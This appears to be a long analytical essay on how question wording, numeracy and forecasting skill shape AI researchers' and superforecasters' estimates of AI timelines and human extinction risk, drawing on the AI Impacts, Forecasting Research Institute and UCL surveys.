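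The experiments with boxes come closest to estimation, since participants had to learn the chances from what they saw. But participants never stated those chances, so the results cannot show whether fear would have raised or lowered their estimates. If relevant fear leads numerate people to gather more evidence, it could make their estimates better informed without biasing them upward or downward.

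## Do AI researchers' estimates change with the wording of the question?

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people can change by decades depending on how the question is worded. Their extinction estimates have changed much less across the wordings tried so far, but nearly all of those asked for a percentage. When a group of college graduates gave odds instead, after reading examples of rare events, their estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. Apparently nobody has tried this with AI researchers.

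### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey with published results, in October 2023, it invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid participants $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those invited.

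The 15% response rate could bias the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to respond. The organisers tried to limit this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median extinction estimate was also the same among participants who had hardly thought about the subject. Response bias matters less for the effects of wording, because AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions of many questions, so the groups answering each version should be similar.

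A bigger limitation is that the answers date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. They are apparently still the newest in the series. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote after the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, still describes them as coming soon.

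### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

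Answers in both formats are points on the same curve. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years should give at least 50% for 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 17 years among participants who named years and after 34 years among those who named probabilities.

This 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier in that time, from 2060 to 2047, as ChatGPT and its rivals were released. Participants who named probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

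It isn't clear why the two formats produce different answers. People may treat the periods in the question as a hint about what is reasonable, and a list that runs to 50 years could make a distant date seem more natural. They may also hesitate to type a probability above 50% for something they feel unsure about, whatever the period. Curve-fitting could also contribute, because one group stated the 50% year directly, while the other group's comes from a fitted curve.

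AI Impacts did not test anyone's numeracy, but published machine learning researchers work with probability curves all the time and could easily have converted one format into the other. However, each person saw only one format and had no reason to convert it, like the accountants who read the disease problem in a single frame. The result suggests that the format of a question can affect people's forecasts even when they are good with numbers.

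Some changes of wording make little difference. AI Impacts asked participants how much society should prioritise AI safety research, after giving half of them an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were nearly the same (p = .56).

### Tasks or occupations

A second comparison produced a much larger gap. AI Impacts asked some participants when every occupation, rather than every task, would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each outcome a 50% chance.

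| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In all three surveys, the dates for occupations were later than the dates for tasks by about 70 years or more. They should be no later, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too.

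Grace and colleagues call this a framing effect only to the extent that the two questions refer to the same event, and they give several reasons for doubt. Participants may not think of occupations as collections of tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

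According to the preprint, participants may also have misread the questions in two ways. They may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. They may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption.

If people imagined different events, each date could be a sincere and consistent forecast, but if thinking about surgeons changed their view of the same event, they had no firm forecast. We can't tell from the survey which happened, so the format with fixed years is better evidence of a pure wording effect, even though its gap is much smaller.

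AI Impacts also used a third, more indirect method, asking participants how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is close to the combined forecast of 24 years for all tasks, and far from the 93 years for all occupations.

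### Four questions about extinction

The surveyors also varied the wording of the extinction question. Each participant received one of three versions and estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first version, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was human inability to control advanced AI. The third added a 100-year limit to the first.

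Everyone also received a question that assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist. They divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
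| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, out of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the finding of a median of at least 5% is robust because it hardly depends on the version of the question. This argument is fair but limited. No version produced a median of 0.1% or 40%, and the 2022 results were very similar.

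But the second version describes a narrower event than the first, because AI advances could cause extinction without humans losing control of AI. For example, a dictator might use an obedient AI to do it. People with consistent beliefs should therefore give the second version a lower probability, yet its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the second version's mean was also higher in 2022.

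The wording affected the estimates, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Or some participants may have read the second version as asking what would happen if humans could not control AI, a question that could reasonably get a higher answer.

Medians can exaggerate or hide the effect of wording. The share of participants who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% in the first version to 51% in the second, but this doubled the median from 5% to 10%, because the median reaches 10% once half the participants give at least that much. Since many people answer in round numbers, two versions could also have the same median of 5% even if the answers really differed.

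The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

The question with five outcomes had the lowest mean, even though it told participants to assume very powerful AI and its worst category was not restricted to extinction or disempowerment. Both features would be expected to raise the mean. Having to divide 100% among the outcomes probably reminded participants of the other possibilities and left less for the worst one. The format seems to have lowered the high estimates, while the median stayed at 5%.

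The other weakness is that none of the versions gave participants examples of very small probabilities or a scale on which to place them. People could type 0.001%, but nothing in the question suggested it. If asking for a percentage makes people's answers too high, it would do so in every version, and the versions would still agree.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a later survey that used the first version of the question with the audience at a Harvard University event. Respondents chose from ranges of probability instead of typing a number, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The format may have contributed to this result, but its effect is hard to isolate because the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra qualification, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys.

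### What happened when people saw examples of rare events?

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported the largest effect of question format, alongside the results of a forecasting tournament on existential risks. They first asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of various catastrophes as percentages. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

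In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. They included:

- 1 in 2 for a fair coin landing tails;
- 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in life;
- 1 in 10,000,000 for a random newborn becoming president of the United States.

Participants then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

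Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of

15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000,

which is nearly six orders of magnitude. For AI, 2% is 1 in 50, so the estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the second set of answers makes extinction from AI a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about the tournament, suggested ways to find out. Researchers could show people the same rare events but write everything as percentages, with 0.00001% for the future president. They could also keep the odds format but use only familiar examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car accident. If people gave tiny estimates only when the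 examples had tiny probabilities, the examples would be influencing their answers.

The lower answers are not necessarily closer to what people believe. A request for a percentage may suggest a number between 1 and 99, but a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests a number with many zeros. Perhaps most of the graduates thought extinction was very unlikely, had no particular figure in mind, and used whatever number seemed to express "very unlikely" on the scale in front of them.

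This also limits how much numeracy can help. Being able to turn 5% into 1 in 20 keeps people's answers consistent if they already have a figure in mind, but it doesn't give a figure to someone who has only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely.

### Would numerate people react in the same way?

There is no direct evidence. In the *FAQ*, Grace says that to her knowledge researchers have observed the effect only once, in the college graduates. Neither the AI researchers in her survey nor the forecasters in the tournament went through the same procedure, and apparently no other highly numerate group has.

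An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the forum in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed careful views on the topics and the superforecasters were used to reasoning about probability. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that quantitative training may make AI researchers less susceptible to such effects.

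Both suggestions are plausible, but a weaker effect could still be very large. If AI researchers' answers fell by a factor of 1,000, far less than the graduates' answers did, an estimate of 5% would become 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Familiarity with the topic may also not reduce the effect for many of them, since only about 10% of the participants in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

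A good test would be cheap compared with existing surveys. AI Impacts could randomly assign its participants to percentages or odds, and to rare examples, familiar examples or none. A numeracy test hard enough to distinguish between researchers would show whether the most numerate were the least affected by the wording. Until then, the best evidence on numerate people's estimates of small probabilities is indirect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

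### Does "5%" mean 5%?

Some people suspect that researchers who answer 5% mean a much smaller chance, such as 0.01%, but aren't used to expressing chances that small. In the *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this.

Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that people are rounding, but it is less effective against the idea that they have no definite number in mind. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

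Grace also points to the rest of the distribution. Many participants answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers were also clumsy attempts to express a minuscule chance. It would be just as odd if many participants sincerely gave answers above 10% but hardly any sincerely gave answers near 5%.

In the first version of the extinction question, 53% of participants answered below 10%. If all of them really meant zero, the median would be zero, because they are more than half the sample. The mean would fall by less than 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 percentage points, from 16.2% to no less than 10.9%. The suspicion that low answers are products of the scale is therefore a serious problem for the claim that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that a large minority of researchers see a risk of 10% or more, unless those higher answers are also products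 of the scale.

She also finds the experiment's result extreme and surprising, and notes that even if it replicated, the answers in odds might be no more reliable than the percentages. Finally, she argues that people who think about AI risk come across other rare events, so if such examples had a lasting effect, people who had thought more about the subject should give lower estimates. But participants who had thought more about it gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument is weaker than the others, because people who find the risk large are more likely to keep thinking about it.

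She concedes that the outcome is ambiguous. The questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and some participants wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Someone who answers 5% may therefore think literal extinction is much less likely than that, without having misused the scale. Journalists omit this when they report that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

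### What other objections did researchers raise?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who objected to asking the question this way at all. They did not discuss tiny probabilities. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that they came from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

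The survey's three versions about extinction did not include the assumption Dietterich mentioned, and the question that did include it produced the lowest mean estimate. The version that came closest to naming a mechanism, the loss of control over AI, produced the highest. A more detailed scenario might have lowered estimates by making the difficulties obvious, but van Erven's objection does not explain the numbers that AI Impacts obtained.

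Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample for not including AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, though they compared only people who replied.

Dietterich's most important point may be that most participants were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. This is consistent with the effects of question format, since a person who had worked through how AI might cause a catastrophe would have a figure, or at least a range, that depended little on how the question was put. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider extinction a real concern. A rough percentage may be enough for that purpose.

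### What do researchers say when nobody asks for a number?

A team at University College London (UCL) avoided the problem of scales by not asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, it surveyed people whose papers on AI were in an online archive and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They answered in their own words.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 3,718 answers to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

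This percentage depends on which categories are included. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although AI Impacts' questions combined disempowerment with extinction, and one of them was about control. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4%, more than the share for jobs but still a small minority.

Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey asked for people's greatest worry, and a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% while worrying most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' participants seem to have done something like this. When they rated how much concern various scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came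 first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The surveys also found similar general attitudes to AI. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report from the team at UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

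Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) completed it. The final analysis used 4,260 (4.3%), after the team removed people who had not clicked to consent. The nearest equivalents in the AI Impacts survey are the 15% who entered any answer and the 14% who reached the end.

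So AI Impacts probably has the more representative sample, but neither sample is good enough to measure how common a view is to within a few percentage points. The surveys differ more in what their answers mean. People answering an open question say what comes to mind first, without estimating how likely it is. When asked for a percentage, even people who had no estimate before will give one, and the college graduates' answers show how much that estimate can depend on the scale.

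## Are numerate forecasters more accurate, including about AI?

More numerate people make somewhat better forecasts, at least on questions that resolve within months or a few years. But numeracy doesn't settle whose extinction estimate to trust. AI experts and superforecasters are both used to working with numbers, yet they disagree widely about extinction, and they have been about equally accurate on shorter-term questions. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

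### How strongly does numeracy predict accuracy?

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament on world politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the forecasts of 743 people in the Good Judgment Project, the team that outperformed its rivals. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Over two years they gave probabilities on an average of 121 questions each, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Their average Brier score was 0.30 on the original scale from 0 to 2, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

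More numerate participants were more accurate, but only slightly. The correlation between numeracy and forecasting error was −.09. This probably understates the relation, because the numeracy test had only three questions and between 86% and 93% of participants got each one right. Its reliability, which measures how well the questions agree with one another, was .11 out of a possible 1. An unreliable test hides part of any real correlation, and the usual correction is to divide by the square root of the reliability:

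−.09 / √.11 ≈ −.27

Because the reliability is so low, the corrected figure is only a rough guess. But *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), reports that some later studies using the harder Berlin Numeracy Test found values close to it. The table's last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more numerate of two randomly chosen participants is also the more accurate, assuming that numeracy and accuracy are normally distributed.

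| Participants | Numeracy test | Correlation with error | Chance that the more numerate person is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (743) | Three easy questions | −.09 | 53% |
| Later tournament, volunteers (326) | Berlin | −.15 | 55% |
| Later tournament, paid online workers (547) | Berlin | −.28 | 59% |

The two later samples come from Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, who found that intelligence in general consistently predicted accuracy. The weaker correlation among volunteers may mean that they differed less in numeracy. Their accuracy scores were also noisier, which lowers any correlation with those scores. Accuracy on one half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the other half at .36 among volunteers and .54 among paid workers. AI researchers presumably differ in numeracy even less than the volunteers did,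 so a numeracy test would do little to identify the best forecasters among them.

Several other things predicted accuracy better than numeracy did in the Good Judgment Project. Scores on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern test, correlated with error at −.23, and scores on political knowledge tests at about −.2. Participants assigned to teams made smaller errors than those who worked alone (−.30). The best predictor was how often people revised their forecasts (−.49), but this correlation disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, and extinction estimates in surveys are usually first forecasts.

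Mellers and colleagues explain why numeracy might help with a question about whether the price of oil will exceed $115 by a given date. A numerate forecaster is more likely to see that the answer depends on how far the price is from $115 and how often it moves that much in a similar period. Extinction has no comparable record, so this advantage may not carry over.

Practice may also reduce the advantage of intelligence. The correlation between Raven's matrices scores and forecasting error was −.22 on the first 50 questions and −.10 on the last 50. Participants regularly saw their forecasting scores, so they could learn from their mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common errors improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Nobody can practise extinction forecasts with this kind of feedback. General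 ability might therefore matter more for them, or there might be too little to learn from for ability to matter at all.

### Which tests pick out good forecasters?

Researchers have since looked for tests that identify good forecasters without waiting for outcomes. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people tests of reasoning and numeracy and asked them to predict future values of quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. Overall test scores correlated at about −.55 with later forecasting error. By the same conversion as in the table, of two people, the one with the better test score would be the better forecaster about 69% of the time.

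The most informative tests measured ratio bias, which Merkle and colleagues call denominator neglect, and the ability to update a probability after new evidence. The Berlin Numeracy Test was less informative than Raven's matrices, though it is quick and may help distinguish among people in the top tenth. A test of resistance to framing was among the least useful. This fits the earlier experiments, in which numeracy protected people from ratio bias but did little to prevent risky-choice framing effects. So the accountants whose choices changed with the wording of the disease problem might still be good forecasters.

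Most of the tests were better at distinguishing between weak forecasters than between strong ones. The same seems to be true of a one-hour assessment that its developers describe in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, and according to a newsletter article with the same title, the assessment is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. It explains 75% of the variation in accuracy, but it includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of numeracy. Sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the developers controlled for general intelligence.

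### Do numerate people know how accurate they are?

Someone can forecast well and still be overconfident. Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, studied confidence in two large Dutch groups. The first was 3,990 readers of a newspaper article about statistics, half of whom had a postgraduate degree. They read about a trial of a heart drug in which 80 of the 800 people who did not take the drug died (10%), compared with 16 of the 100 who took it (16%). The drug was no help, but a reader who compared only the numbers of deaths might think it was. Participants rated how helpful the drug was from 1 to 7, then how confident they were in that rating.

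Among the least numerate readers, 27% were overconfident, compared with 8% of the most numerate. In the second group, 1,418 participants in a national numeracy survey, the figures were 29% and 16%. So numeracy was still related to overconfidence among people who were mostly highly educated. *Numerate Individuals Are Less Biased and Know It*, a conference poster by Ybarra, Cokely and colleagues (2019), reports that numeracy also predicted how accurately people judged their own bias.

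The drug study is weak evidence about calibration, though, because it involved a single judgment. More numerate people were more likely to see that the drug didn't work, and people who saw this could hardly count as overconfident. Some of the difference in overconfidence may therefore reflect who got the answer right. The Uppsala study, which used 100 geography statements per person, is a better test, and more numerate people were less overconfident there too.

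In tournaments, good forecasters stand out more for their discrimination than for their calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. In a new analysis of data from the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that discrimination on one set of questions correlated at −.57 with error on another set, while calibration error correlated at only .36. Most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated. A correlation between numeracy and overall accuracy is therefore not direct evidence that numerate people are better calibrated.

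### How far apart are AI experts and superforecasters on extinction?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The survey of college graduates whose answers fell sharply when they gave odds also came from this tournament. The table shows median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

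| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

AI experts thus gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups also differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other topic, and few people changed their minds during the tournament, although it offered money for persuading others. Poor numeracy is unlikely to explain such a large gap between these two groups.

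The way the tournament recruited experts could explain some of it. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One commenter on the forum post suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could cause extinction. Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason not to treat 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

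People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Someone's extinction estimate for AI may therefore depend partly on how fragile they think the world is, not only on what they know about AI.

### Who was more accurate by 2025?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

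However, the experts did better on AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
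| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A simple way to weigh this evidence is to divide the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters', which gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, these would multiply to about 65, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to one surprise, the results favour the experts by roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is a modest advantage, and even the experts thought each outcome less likely than not.

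Both superforecasters and experts expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. One possible explanation is that experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

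Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule would likewise score well on an extinction question that resolves in 2030, but that wouldn't show that the long-run risk is small.

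The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each risk by 2100 was close to zero. So even someone who believes that forecasting skill carries over to predicting extinction can't use these accuracy scores to choose between estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

With 169 people, a true correlation of .15 could easily show up as zero, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill. The questions also covered many topics. A participant's record on AI alone might be more relevant to extinction from AI, but the four AI outcomes are too few and too closely related to measure it. A commenter on the tournament's announcement points to some forecasters with strong recent records, such as the group Samotsvety, who give higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster, but acknowledges that this sample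 is small and selective.

### What does an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis show?

AI researchers' own forecasts can be checked in a similar way. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when 39 tasks would be feasible for AI, and received about 250 answers per task. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize, included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

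The survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. AI may therefore have reached this milestone some months before the proof appeared, which would make the forecast slightly worse. The researchers also gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets that standard. This second miss adds little evidence because the same proof settles both questions.

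Missing the middle date by 24 years sounds like a gross error, but a forecast of 50% within 27 years leaves room for an early result. Suppose a researcher thought that the chance was the same in every year until it happened. An even chance within 27 years then implies a chance within three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%.

Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so the proof should surprise this researcher, but it doesn't show that they are badly calibrated. It does favor someone who had said 30% over them, by a factor of about four. The survey's combined curve may have had a different shape, and individual researchers gave a wide range of dates, so some may have expected a result this soon.

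Picking the most spectacular of 39 milestones after it has happened also makes the forecasts look worse than they may be. If every task had a 7% chance of becoming feasible within three years, we would expect about three of the 39 to do so. A fair test would score every task, including those that AI still can't do, and check whether about half had become feasible by the dates at which researchers gave them an even chance. Even then, the tasks would not be 39 independent pieces of evidence, because a general acceleration in AI would bring many of them forward together.

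Still, the proof fits a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI. The tournament's experts and superforecasters did so on all four outcomes in the table, and the surveyed researchers expected the mathematics milestone to come far later than it did. This suggests that people who forecast AI in 2022 and 2023 tended to expect too little progress, whatever their skill with numbers.

Raising everyone's extinction estimate in proportion would be a mistake, because an estimate for 2100 depends both on whether very capable AI arrives by then and on how dangerous it would be. A researcher who was already confident that it would arrive by then learns little about whether it will from a proof in 2026. Earlier arrival might leave less time to make AI safe, but the date of a proof is not evidence about how hard that would be.

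### What can stand in for an outcome?

Nobody can score extinction forecasts in time to use the results, so researchers look for substitutes, such as coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities fit together. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a small study in which scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated at −.50 with forecasting error on 11 questions about politics, economics and public health. The correlation for the Berlin Numeracy Test was −.28 in related work, so coherence may predict accuracy better than numeracy does.

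Coherence is less helpful for judging forecasts of extinction itself. Dividing all of a forecaster's estimates by ten would leave them just as coherent, so we can't use coherence to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

Another substitute compares a forecaster with the crowd. A *proxy score* works like a Brier score, but with the crowd's combined forecast c in place of the outcome:

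proxy score = 2(p − c)²

Here p is the person's own probability, and a lower score is better. In the Good Judgment Project, people's proxy scores on some questions correlated at .60 with their actual errors on other questions. The method works because a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, too, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation.

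When the whole crowd is wrong, people who share its mistake get better proxy scores than people who don't. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would have had a much worse proxy score than someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 2.3%. For extinction, the score also depends on which crowd is used, because the AI experts and the superforecasters disagree.

Researchers can instead ask people to predict what others will say, which is called *reciprocal scoring* when those others are a group with a good record. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from every source. This slightly favours the superforecasters' position. However, a person who believes the risk is 10% can correctly predict that superforecasters will say 1%. Also, if low estimates were common in the tournament, participants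 who shared them could have done well just by assuming that others agreed with them.

Questions about the near future are the most direct substitute, because they eventually have answers. In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also review, calibration on short-term questions correlated at .53 with calibration on longer-term ones. That is encouraging, but the longer-term questions covered only the next few years, and all of them were about kinds of political events that experts had seen before.

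Questions that resolve sooner are also useful here only if they bear on the disagreement about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people in two groups, one that gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and one that gave 0.12%. It asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Participants expected the best question to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, so they mainly disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Forecasters who predict further AI milestones correctly may therefore understand the pace of progress without being right about extinction.

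The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk from those who don't.

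## Do extinction percentages from AI researchers express worry?

Nobody can yet check which extinction estimates are accurate, but it may be possible to find out why one researcher says 1% and another says 50%. Worry is one possible reason. The argument for it from the laboratory findings goes like this:

1. AI researchers are highly numerate.
2. Numerate people draw clearer feelings from numbers, and this is as true among experts as it is among the general public.
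3. Feelings about numbers affect the estimates people give, as well as their reactions to figures they read.

If all of this is right, an extinction estimate partly expresses how the researcher feels about extinction. Researchers are almost certainly good with numbers, but there is very little evidence that feelings about numbers change the estimates people give.

### How numerate are AI researchers?

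Apparently nobody has published AI researchers' scores on a numeracy test. The closest group with known scores is the accountants who averaged 11.2 out of 14. About 900 of the Dutch newspaper readers whom Ghazal and colleagues tested worked in computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, but those fields are much broader than AI research.

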